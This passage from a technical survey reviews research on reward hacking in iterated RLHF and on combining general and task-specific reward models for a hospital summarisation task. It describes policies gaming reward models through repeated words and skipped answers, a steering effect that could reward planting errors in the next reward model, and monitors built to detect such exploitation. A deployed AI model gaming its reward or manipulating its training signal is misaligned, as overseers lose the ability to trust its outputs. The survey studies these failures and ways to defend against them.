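The test should run for at least six rounds, since gains flattened after about three and an unchanged general model might cause problems only later. In each round, the researchers would record gold reward against KL and measure how strongly the two reward models' errors correlate on the latest policy's responses. If combining the models helped only in the first round, that would mean general data substitute for early feedback, whereas a benefit that lasted into the fifth or sixth round would mean general data provide something that repeated task-specific feedback does not.

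The test would need a manageable amount of computing power. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours per seed on a single A100 processor, plus 18 hours for scoring by the gold model. At that scale, seven rewards with eight seeds each and six rounds would need roughly 4,500 processor-hours, or under a week on 32 processors. Specialists' time would cost more, but the test needs some because a simulation cannot reveal mistakes that its gold models share with the reward models. Doctors would have to read a sample of each round's summaries, including some that both reward models had scored highly.

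## Can retraining make drift worse, and how can it be caught?

New labels correct a reward model's mistakes, but people can label only the responses that the policy writes. Training the policy to score highly therefore also changes the data used to train the next reward model. In theory, this can keep the policy away from good responses however often developers retrain the reward model, so they need ways to detect problems during training. Nearly all the evidence comes from systems with one source of reward, which researchers either retrained on one kind of data or left unchanged, so it applies only indirectly to combining a general reward model with a task-specific one.

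### How a policy shapes its next reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe iterated RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. Let θ be the policy's weights and φ the reward model's. Retraining on the responses of policy θ produces a reward model with weights φ*(θ), so the objective that the policy really faces is

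F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)),

where J is the usual average reward minus the KL penalty. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient that PPO follows, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the *parameter-steering* term, measures how a small change in the policy would alter the next reward model and how much reward the policy would gain or lose as a result.

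The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Otherwise, retraining could lead to several different reward models, and φ*(θ) would not be well defined. The derivation also assumes that developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates.

Computing the exact steering term is impractical for a large model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify it. If people rate single responses and the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the corrected reward is

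r(x, y) − γ · (r(x, y) − U(x, y)) · |∇r(x, y)|².

U is the response's true quality and γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor is the squared length of the gradient of the score with respect to φ, which measures how easily training on the response would change its score. Suppose the hospital's task-specific model gives 2.8 to a string of drug names whose true quality is −1, and 0.9 to a readable summary whose true quality is 1.1. With γ = 0.5 and a last factor of 1, the corrected rewards are 0.9 for the drug names and 1.0 for the summary. The policy no longer gains by writing the drug names, because the correction accounts for the fall in their score once doctors have labelled them.

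Training that ignores the steering term can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. People then label those responses and retraining lowers their scores, but the policy can move on to other responses that the new reward model overrates. If the reward model is too simple to fit the true standard for all responses, correcting its scores for some can also make its scores for others less accurate. The policy may then never settle on good responses, even if every label is honest.

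The exact steering term can act as a safeguard, but it can also reward harmful behaviour. Because it counts a response's effect on all the policy's future scores, it would reward a policy for introducing into the reward model a mistake that raised its scores elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that steering could explain sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The simplified correction avoids this problem by counting only a response's effect on its own score, which accurate labels move towards the correct value.

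### Testing the correction

Two toy experiments show the collapse. In the first, the policy outputs 50 numbers, and quality is highest when the first three equal 2 and the rest equal 0. The reward model is linear, so it can represent a direction in which quality improves but not the point where it peaks. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training pushed the 47 irrelevant numbers further from 0, and true quality fell. With the correction, the policy came close to the peak.

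The second experiment used ten numbers and, as the reward model, a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. It ran for 4,000 rounds, and the reward model was trained on only the 50 most recent samples. Ordinary training approached the best output and then drifted away from it, while corrected training reached it. Five random seeds gave similar results. In both toy experiments, however, the correction used the true quality U, which no developer has.

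The neural network also violated the theory's main assumption, because its loss curved downwards in some direction at all 81 points where the researchers measured the curvature during training. Even so, the simplified correction changed the policy in nearly the same direction as a version that used the full curvature, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956.

In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 prompts. The policy generated eight short responses to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest reward. The gold standard was an unchanged copy of the model, which ranked text higher the more predictable it was under that copy. The researchers updated only the reward model's final layer, which makes the loss convex, but they took just one optimisation step every four prompts, far short of training to convergence.

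A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the final policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The policy trained with the correction won 440 comparisons against the ordinarily trained policy and lost 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. But this version used the gold model on all eight candidates, whereas ordinary training used it only to label the one selected. Some of the advantage may therefore come from extra information about quality.

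A second version needs no extra gold scores. It estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered a response's score relative to the alternative, the response was probably overrated and may still be overrated. On candidates from training, this estimate had the right sign 93% of the time. The resulting policy won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties. The paper's one-sided test gives p = 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057, so the advantage is small and uncertain.

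The experiment also does not show collapse in a language model, because it compares finished policies rather than tracking whether ordinary training got worse over time. Predictable text is not necessarily truthful, so the final test measured a different quality from the one the training labels rewarded.

### Why overoptimisation shrank in another study

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimisation shrank over four rounds of RLHF, which seems to contradict the theory. Differences between the experiments could explain this.

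One difference is how much data the developers keep. When Gauthier and colleagues let the reward model in their second toy example train on every sample collected so far, ordinary training came close to the best output. Increasing the memory from one sample to 500 had not reliably helped. Wolf and colleagues also got their best results by pooling the data from every round. But the amount of data kept can't fully explain the difference, because they saw improvement even with only the latest round's data.

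The reward model's capacity also matters. Widening the toy reward model's layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed the collapse. Wolf and colleagues retrained a whole language model in each round, and that model could fit far more complicated preferences than the toy networks.

Another difference is that the policy in the toy examples continued from its latest position through hundreds or thousands of rounds, while Wolf and colleagues' best policies restarted from the supervised policy every round. Restarting interrupts this cycle because the new policy starts training against the corrected reward model before it has moved towards any of that model's mistakes.

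These explanations are inferences, since neither study varied all these factors together. They do suggest that a hospital with only a few thousand comparisons and a small budget should avoid certain shortcuts. Retraining only the final layer of the reward model, discarding old comparisons and continuing from the last policy is the combination that most resembles the experiments in which training collapsed.

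### Would an unchanged general model act as an anchor?

A policy cannot influence a reward model that nobody retrains. If the hospital uses

(1 − w) · r_general + w · r_task

as its reward and retrains only the task-specific model, the steering term is w times as large as it would be with the task-specific model alone. At equal weights, ordinary training ignores half as much. This follows from the formula for the gradient and is not an experimental result.

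An unchanged general model could also keep penalizing faults that no longer appear in later data. Once the doctors' labels have stopped the policy from writing strings of drug names, later comparisons contain no such text. If the hospital trains only on the latest comparisons, its task-specific model may stop penalizing repetition, and the next policy may return to it. The general model would still give garbled text a low score. Keeping all the doctors' comparisons would also protect against this, however, so the general model helps most with faults the doctors have never seen.

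Freezing the general reward model prevents the policy from influencing it, but the model keeps the flaws it had from the start and goes stale as the policy changes. If it overrates a reassuring closing sentence by two points, weighting the two reward models equally gives every summary with that sentence an undeserved point in every round. The doctors may object each time, but their labels change only the task-specific model. Restarting the policy wouldn't help either, because each new policy could learn the same flaw again.

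The hospital could instead train the task-specific part, g, as a correction to the general score, making the reward r_general + g. It would train g on the doctors' comparisons so that the sum predicted their choices. If the doctors kept rejecting summaries with the reassuring sentence, g would learn to subtract the undeserved points that r_general gave those summaries.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested this arrangement outside language modelling. They kept a hand-written reward fixed and relearned a correction each round from all the preferences collected so far. Their four simulated tasks were setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes in a grid. The fixed rewards were badly flawed. For example, the traffic reward was the vehicles' average speed,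 which a policy could raise by blocking the on-ramp so that no other vehicles could join the motorway.

Simulated preferences compared behaviour from the current policy with behaviour from a separate reference policy. The training loss kept the correction near zero when the fixed reward already ranked a pair correctly. When the ranking was wrong, the loss favoured lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. Both effects weakened in later rounds so that enough evidence could override them.

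With three seeds per task, this method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training, including learning a reward from preferences alone. It was also more stable in three of the four tasks. Another method started from the same fixed reward but did worse, using the ordinary preference loss and comparing the current policy's attempts only with each other. Success therefore also depended on which attempts were compared and how the correction was trained. Longer training against the repaired reward eventually made the insulin policy worse.

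These experiments support treating an unchanged reward as a starting point that feedback can override. The fixed part of the reward was a hand-written rule for the task, whereas a general reward model has broad knowledge and errors that are harder to spot. The experiments therefore don't show that a general reward model would keep a language model aligned over many rounds.

### Monitoring the balance between several scores

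A monitor can sometimes detect reward hacking from the reward itself, if the reward has several parts. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference model that compares responses along three learned dimensions. On the paper's data, these correspond roughly to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness.

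For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the preference model calculates how strongly each one beats the others on each dimension. The method standardises the results within each dimension before adding them.

The drift monitor looks at the scores before standardisation. Let α_l(t) be dimension l's share of the total variance between responses at training step t. The monitor calculates

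D(t) = Σ α_l(t) · log(α_l(t)/α_l(0)),

which is the KL divergence between the current shares and the initial ones. If three equal shares become 80%, 10% and 10%, D rises from 0 to 0.46. The idea is that a policy exploiting one dimension will produce responses that differ mainly along it.

When D exceeds a threshold, a controller calculates a multiplier (α_l(0)/α_l(t))^γ for each dimension, with γ between 0 and 1, rescales the multipliers to average 1, and applies them to the dimensions' weights. In the example, setting γ to 0.5 lowers the dominant dimension's multiplier to 0.45 and raises the others to 1.27. The controller also strengthens the KL penalty. Both changes fade once the shares return towards their original balance.

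Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred its answers to a reference model's, after correcting for length. With an 8-billion-parameter preference model, the full method reached 56.5% after three passes through the prompts, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size. Most of the gain came from having several dimensions, since the method reached only 44.2% with one.

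The controller mattered more as training continued. The table shows how many percentage points it added to the win rate.

| Size of preference model | After 3 passes | After 5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 3.95 | 10.91 |
| 8 billion parameters | 3.67 | 8.65 |

After one pass, the controller had made almost no difference. With a very low threshold, training did worse than with no controller, because the controller corrected changes that were real improvements.

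The preference model never changed during these experiments, so they are evidence about long training, not repeated retraining. A hospital could monitor its general and task-specific scores in a similar way, but after each retraining it would need a new baseline for each score's share of the variance. It would also need to distinguish exploitation from progress, since the task-specific share might also grow if the policy learned to write as tersely as the doctors wanted. The monitor would miss a fluent summary with a wrong dose that raised both scores together, because it measures only the balance between them.

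### Adding penalties as hacks appear

Another approach is to read the policy's responses during training and look for suspicious habits. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* with a method called Dynalize. They tested it on clinical counselling replies and short stories, neither of which a program can mark as correct. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' judgements, which makes it a good example of a task-specific reward model. The story reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories.

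Every five training steps, a large language model receives 32 recent responses, their reward scores, and a note of which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for undesirable patterns among the reinforced responses and can describe one new pattern to penalise, provided that the pattern appears in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller language model then checks every new response against the current list. The reward becomes

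r(x, y) − 0.5 · (number of penalised patterns in the response).

The method drops a penalty when none of the responses sampled at a training step triggers it.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on each task. They judged the policies with two outside benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories. The late average covers checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

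| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Late average | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, its scores from that model kept rising while its benchmark scores fell, the usual sign of overoptimisation. The policy trained with Dynalize ended with lower scores from the reward model but better benchmark results. Both policies still finished below their best checkpoints, so Dynalize did not stop the decline completely.

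The language model GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so the method might only have trained the policy to score well with that judge. When another language model, Kimi-K3, judged the benchmark instead, the final score was still higher with Dynalize (4.06) than without it (3.54).

Some of the hacks were overused words. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Neither word is a fault in a single response, so a judge who looks at one response at a time might never object. The habits also spread into the policy's written reasoning, which the reward model did not score. In story-writing tasks, the share of reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

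Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model. They paired responses that triggered a penalty with clean responses to the same prompts that the old reward model had scored in its top quarter. Adding about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 training examples barely changed its accuracy on ordinary test pairs, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the new reward model, benchmark scores again rose and then fell. Most of the patterns that Dynalize found this time were new.

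This is the chase that Gauthier and colleagues describe, in a much larger language model. But the result covers only one retraining, and psychologists did not label the new pairs. Using the old reward model to choose clean responses may also have carried over some of its other mistakes. Fresh human comparisons might have worked better, so the result doesn't refute the improvement that Wolf and colleagues saw with new gold labels.

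For a hospital, the language model that proposes penalties would serve much the same purpose as a general reward model, with the advantage that doctors could read its penalties. They could remove a penalty for terse sentences, for example, before it did any harm. But they could not rely on the model to find every fault, because Dynalize detects a habit only after the policy has begun to repeat it, and a model that reads summaries without the patients' records cannot detect a wrong dose.

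### Detecting responses that look unlike earlier ones

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for hacked responses inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. A term in the training loss penalises information in the list that does not help to predict preferences. This method, called an *information bottleneck*, is meant to discard misleading cues such as length.

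The researchers run the supervised policy's responses through InfoRM and record the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the resulting lists. They then measure how unusual a new response with list s is by its Mahalanobis distance,

√((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)).

This measure accounts for which features normally occur together, unlike ordinary distance. A response could be an outlier even if its length and number of warnings were each common, because responses that short rarely contain that many warnings.

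If the original lists follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which can be used to set a cut-off. The detector flags a response if fewer than 1% of the supervised policy's responses should be that far from the mean. The warning signal is the share of responses flagged, which should be near 1% for the supervised policy and rise if the new policy starts writing very different text.

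Miao and colleagues tested the idea with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled responses as hacked if they were excessively cautious, off the point, or wordy and repetitive. The hacked responses were consistently far from the supervised policy's responses, while the other responses stayed close to them. With ordinary reward models, the share of hacked responses started low and rose sharply during training.

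The distance can also serve as a penalty during training. In a comparison using Llama 2 7B and helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred responses from the policy trained with this penalty 45.5% of the time and those from a policy trained with a worst-case ensemble 16.7% of the time. Against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, the figures were 66.3% and 9.6%. The distance penalty lets the policy change its wording as long as the compressed list stays within its usual range, which may explain the advantage over KL.

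A hospital could not simply add this detector to a downloaded general reward model, because when the researchers tried the same analysis inside an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. The hospital could train its own task-specific model with a bottleneck, but each retraining would change the meaning of the compressed list, so the hospital would have to keep the supervised policy's responses and recalculate μ and Σ every round.

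Distance from the starting policy is also an imperfect sign of bad quality. If the doctors want terse notes and the supervised policy wrote long ones, successful training might look like reward hacking. A summary with one wrong digit in a dose may stay well within the normal range of distances. GPT-4's labels cover conspicuous faults, so the tests provide little evidence about errors that only a specialist would notice.

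### Checking against independent measures of quality

Disagreement between reward models cannot reveal an error they share, so Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the models' scores with outside measures of quality, which they call anchors and do not include in the reward. An anchor could be a doctor's rating, a program that checks doses, or a reward model that the developers keep out of training.

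A single noisy anchor makes the reward models look less accurate than they are. If the hospital's combined reward has an error variance of 1 and one doctor's ratings have an independent error variance of 0.5, the differences between the rewards and the ratings have a variance of 1.5. The hospital cannot tell how much of that variance comes from the doctor's errors.

Two anchors can separate the reward's error from the doctors' errors. If e is the reward's error on a response and η_1 and η_2 are the errors of two doctors' ratings, the measured differences are e − η_1 and e − η_2. When the three errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the average product of the two differences is the variance of e alone, here 1. To remove constants that affect every response to a prompt, the hospital can take two summaries of each visit and compute how much each difference changes from one summary to the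 other. It then multiplies the two changes, averages the products across visits, and divides by two.

In simulations, this method recovered a true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002, however noisy the anchors were. Real anchors are less dependable. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families that they had kept out of the ensembles. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended responses, which the models tended to rank in opposite orders. Either at least one model is a poor guide to quality on open-ended tasks, or the two measure different things.

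The method can also misjudge the reward's error when the anchors share errors. If both doctors tend to overlook the same omission, the method counts their shared mistake as part of the reward's error. If they and the reward model all overrate confident prose, the reward can look more accurate than it is. A doctor and a dose-checking program would be a better pair than two doctors with the same training, though a program can measure only part of a summary's quality.

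Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed upper limit on the error variance. They tested it on 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, using the answer key as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The typical estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling uncertainty was about 0.61, so the limit was too loose to be useful in all 855 configurations they tested. Shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would take roughly 100,000 pairs. Even a hospital that could afford a few hundred expert ratings each round would get only a rough estimate of the variance, without a useful guaranteed limit.

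Those ratings could still catch a common fault. If 1% of summaries contain a wrong dose, a doctor who checks 100 random summaries against the records has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and checking 300 raises the chance to 95%. The sample should be random, because summaries flagged by a monitor would give a misleading estimate of how common the fault is. The doctor could read the flagged summaries separately to look for new kinds of mistake.

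A general reward model could serve as an anchor or as part of the reward, but using it for both would weaken the check. Once the policy trains against the model, a high score may mean only that the policy has learned to exploit the model's flaws. The hospital could use one general model in the reward and keep another, with different pretraining and preference data, for monitoring. If the second model's scores fell while the training reward rose, the doctors would know which round's summaries to examine first.

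## How have trained language models used several rewards at once?

Developers have trained large language models with several rewards since at least 2023, but they have seldom added a general score to a task-specific score for the same response. More often, they give each kind of prompt or each stage of training its own main reward. Their technical reports describe these methods but usually do not compare the trained model with one that differs only in its rewards, so they cannot show how much combining rewards helped. Two experiments, from 2025 and 2026, compare rewards more directly. All of this evidence is indirect for pairing a general and a task-specific reward model in iterated RLHF, because the developers who used several rounds of human feedback did not test such a pair.

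### Two reward models and a switch

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained the chatbots in a family of open language models with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta used separate models because the two aims can conflict. For example, instructions for making a bomb may be what a user asked for, but they are unsafe to give.

Each reward model was trained on both general and task-specific data. Meta's annotators supplied about 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, and the team added samples from open datasets that held another 1.5 million. The open data did not seem to make the reward models worse. The team kept it, hoping it would help the models generalise and make them harder to exploit, but reported no test of either effect.

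The safety model's training data provide stronger support for mixing. A tenth of the data came from helpfulness comparisons, which were especially useful for ranking two responses that were both safe. Such pairs made up 47% of Meta's safety data. When both responses meet the specialist standard, the model needs another basis for ranking them, which general data can provide.

The table shows pair accuracy on Meta's own test pairs. Open Assistant and SteamSHP-XL were reward models that anyone could download at the time.

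| Reward model | Helpfulness pairs | Safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Meta's safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4, prompted to choose | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Open Assistant | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| SteamSHP-XL | 52.8% | 43.8% |

Specialising gained seven points on helpfulness but less than two on safety. The downloaded models did little better than guessing, and one did worse. Newer open reward models are more accurate, but a hospital should still test one on summaries from its own policy before relying on it.

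During PPO, a rule chose which of the two scores to use:

R(x, y) = R_safety(x, y) if the prompt is tagged as risky or R_safety(x, y) < 0.15, and R_help(x, y) otherwise.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The team then converted the chosen score R to log(R/(1 − R)), standardised the results and subtracted a KL penalty. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. The team therefore had to rely heavily on the tags on risky prompts.

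The formula can also rank a probably unsafe response above a safe one. Suppose that an untagged prompt gets one response with a safety score of 0.14 and another that is perfectly safe but useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The first gets a reward of 0.14 and the second only 0.05, even though the first falls below the safety threshold. As with GDPO's gate, responses that fail need a clearly lower reward than those that pass. Above the threshold, the safety score doesn't affect the reward on untagged prompts, so the policy has no incentive to be safer than the threshold requires.

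Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot, called RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons of the latest version's responses. It trained the first versions with *rejection sampling*, which is best-of-n sampling followed by training on the selected responses, and used PPO only at the end.

Version 3 learned only from responses sampled from version 2, and some of its abilities got worse, including writing poems that rhyme. The team then added the best responses from all earlier versions to the training data and saw considerable improvement, though it published no figures. The remedy for this drift in the policy was to keep old data, as it was for the reward models in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

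### One reward model with a prompt for each standard

Running several reward models takes memory and time. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a single *conditional* reward model that receives a different system prompt, or standing instruction, for each kind of preference. The developers trained it on 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue, poetry, summaries, code, mathematics and other areas. During PPO, they placed the instruction for the prompt's domain before each response, so each response got a single score based on that domain's standard.

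A hospital could instead have such a model score each summary twice, with instructions to judge once as a doctor and once as a general reader. The two scores would probably share errors because they come from the same network.

The developers also changed the Bradley-Terry loss. Let P be the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice. The loss for a pair is

−(1 − 2 · max(0, P − ½))² · log P.

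The first factor is 1 when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model grows more confident in the correct ranking. At P = 0.9, it is 0.04, so easy pairs hardly affect training. This could matter when mixing a million general comparisons with a few thousand specialized ones, since the general pairs that the model already ranks correctly would no longer outweigh the rest.

A second loss term, −log(5 + r) − log(5 − r), keeps every score r between −5 and 5 because it grows without bound as r approaches either limit. Bradley-Terry training depends only on the gap between two scores, so it leaves open what constant is added to all of them. The second term fixes that constant, because for a given gap it is smallest when the two scores are equally far above and below zero. The developers wanted a stable range so that they could replace the reward model without retuning PPO, a practical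 need in iterated RLHF.

The developers ran three rounds and repaired the reward model in two ways. The *fast path* dealt with specific hacks. After each round, the developers looked for patterns the policy was exploiting and built preference pairs from its early and late responses to expose them. They found that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely stop a given pattern. The *slow path* sent responses from several stages of training to professional annotators. Their labels took a long time to arrive, so each round used only those available when it began.

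Twenty pairs is very few, but that figure is for one known pattern. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to their counselling reward model, and the next policy mostly exploited new patterns. Both results could be true, since closing one loophole does not close others. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* does not compare three rounds with one, or the conditional model with separate models, so it supports the fast path as a repair that needs few pairs but leaves open how long the repair lasts.

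### Using the preference reward late and briefly

Once developers began to train models on problems with checkable answers, they had a task reward that was much harder to exploit than a learned one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose last stage of reinforcement learning combined this kind of reward with learned preferences:

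reward = rule-based reward + (reward model's score + format reward) + language reward.

The main terms in this sum apply to different prompts. Rules score the answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic. On other prompts, a helpfulness or safety reward model scores the answer, depending on which dataset the prompt came from. The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language. It slightly reduced performance, but the developers accepted this because it made the reasoning easier to read.

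The helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary, so that it interferes less with the reasoning, while the safety reward model scores the whole response. The developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by an earlier DeepSeek model. That model compared each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the developers kept only the pairs with a clear winner. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset to discourage a bias towards long answers.

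The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the preference rewards were used only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Over the whole stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its accuracy on a mathematics competition changed little, from 78.1% to 79.8%. The AlpacaEval gain may overstate how much people would prefer the new responses, because a language model judges the test and the helpfulness reward was trained on another language model's judgements, and both may favour qualities that people do not.

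In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon order post-training by exposure to reward hacking, with rewards that are hard to exploit first. They start from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they train it with reinforcement learning in seven stages: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. For the RLHF stage, they use an open general reward model with 8 billion parameters from the Skywork family and collect no new human labels.

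This is the closest any of these recipes comes to the hospital's plan to download a general model, though here training uses the general model after the task rewards instead of alongside them. Its role was also limited to two problems left by the earlier stages. They had made the final responses longer without making them more useful, and none of their rewards had checked for harmful or incoherent text.

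Finding suitable prompts for the general model was difficult, and Chang and colleagues report three failures:

- Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations, noticeably damaged coding and instruction following.
- With the more varied prompts of HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts about tool use or complex instructions did not work, because the reward model could not tell reliably whether a response met all the requirements.

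They used the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that remained after they removed examples with missing or degenerate responses. The table shows results before and after the final stage. Arena-Hard is a test in which a language model compares responses with those of an older model.

| Test | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% |
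| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 85.0% | 83.8% |

The general model improved open-ended writing and left the tested skills almost unchanged. Chang and colleagues point out that the order of the stages does not guarantee this, since every later stage updates the same weights. They stopped the run at its 29th iteration, and its short length presumably explains much of the result. They say some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled tests, and they did not train a version with the stages in another order.

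The length penalty lowered the scores of overlong responses, but only when those scores were positive. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary, so the cutoff for which responses can be penalised is arbitrary too. In the original HH-RLHF data, even the preferred responses averaged −4.2. A developer who uses this rule with another reward model should first check where its scores lie relative to zero.

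### Adding a preference score to a task score

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, did add the two kinds of reward for a single response. Their model has 8 billion parameters and answers questions about images, documents and videos. Its reward is

R = R_accuracy + R_format + R_repetition + ½ · R_preference.

The preference score comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers standardise it across the responses to the same prompt. A rule checks short answers with 98% accuracy. Rules handle longer answers badly, so the researchers use a reward based on probabilities for those.

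The preference score's influence depends on how hard the question is, even though the score is multiplied by only one half. Suppose that accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it is uncorrelated with preference. If half of the responses are right, accuracy and preference contribute equally to the variation in reward. If 90% are right, preference accounts for about three-quarters of the variation, and if all are right, it accounts for all of it. The general reward therefore has the most influence on questions that the policy almost always answers correctly, where a developer may well want style to matter more.

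The sum can also rank a wrong answer first, because a preference lead of more than two standard deviations outweighs the extra point for a right answer. Gaps that large are common between the highest and lowest scores in a group of eight. If a wrong answer would be dangerous, a gate would be safer than a sum.

Like DeepSeek's helpfulness model, this reward model scores only the final answer. When Yu and colleagues used it to score long chains of reasoning, which differ greatly from ordinary responses, training became unstable and the results got worse. A hospital whose policy reasons before it writes should likewise give its general model only the finished summary. The published experiments test the probability-based reward but not the preference score, so readers cannot tell from them how much the general model contributed.

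### Rubrics and programs take over the task-specific part

Many recent systems replace the learned reward model for the task with *rubrics*, lists of explicit criteria, and *verifiers*, programs or language models that check whether a response meets them. A rubric for visit summaries might ask whether the text lists every changed dose and names the date of the next appointment. A language model answers each question, and a formula turns the answers into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that this extends training with checkable rewards to open-ended tasks but makes it depend heavily on the quality of the verifier. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), recent reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi suggest that large developers have also adopted such rewards.

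The hospital's doctors could read a rubric, correct it in an afternoon and apply the new version to the next batch, whereas changing a learned reward model takes new comparisons and retraining. But a rubric would miss preferences that doctors have never put into words, which comparisons can capture.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with reward models. The researchers generated a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions that people had given to chatbots. To find useful criteria, they had a language model read responses of varying quality and list possible failures. A 72-billion-parameter language model then scored each response 25 times on every item, and a program also checked the items that code could verify. The researchers used the weighted average of the scores to choose the better of two responses, then trained a 7-billion-parameter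 policy on these choices with DPO.

The table compares this method with two open general reward models and with the same judge without a checklist. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and the table uses its strictest scoring. InFoBench breaks more open-ended instructions into requirements.

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5% | 78.1% |
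| Skywork reward model | 68.0% | 82.0% |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| Checklist | 72.6% | 84.1% |

The general reward models improved performance on open-ended instructions but worsened it on precise ones. The judge did worse on both tests without its checklist, so explicit criteria account for much of the benefit. On AlpacaEval, though, the Skywork model beat the checklist by a wide margin, which suggests that it rewarded qualities the checklists did not cover.

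The checklists also had a loophole. In early runs, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every item. The researchers then added a requirement to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, that the response address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material, and suit its context. Like the hospital's pair, this uses a general standard to catch what the specific criteria miss. The paper gives no measurement of how well the addition worked.

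### Two rewards trained apart, in sequence and together

The recipes leave open whether to train a model on its rewards one at a time or all at once. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared these options, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each time. For mathematics problems, a program checked the model's answer against the correct one. For ordinary chat prompts, an open general reward model called Athene scored the response. The policy learned through an online form of DPO, generating new responses throughout training.

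| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics only | 58.7% | 34.9% |
| Chat only | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7% | 62.3% |
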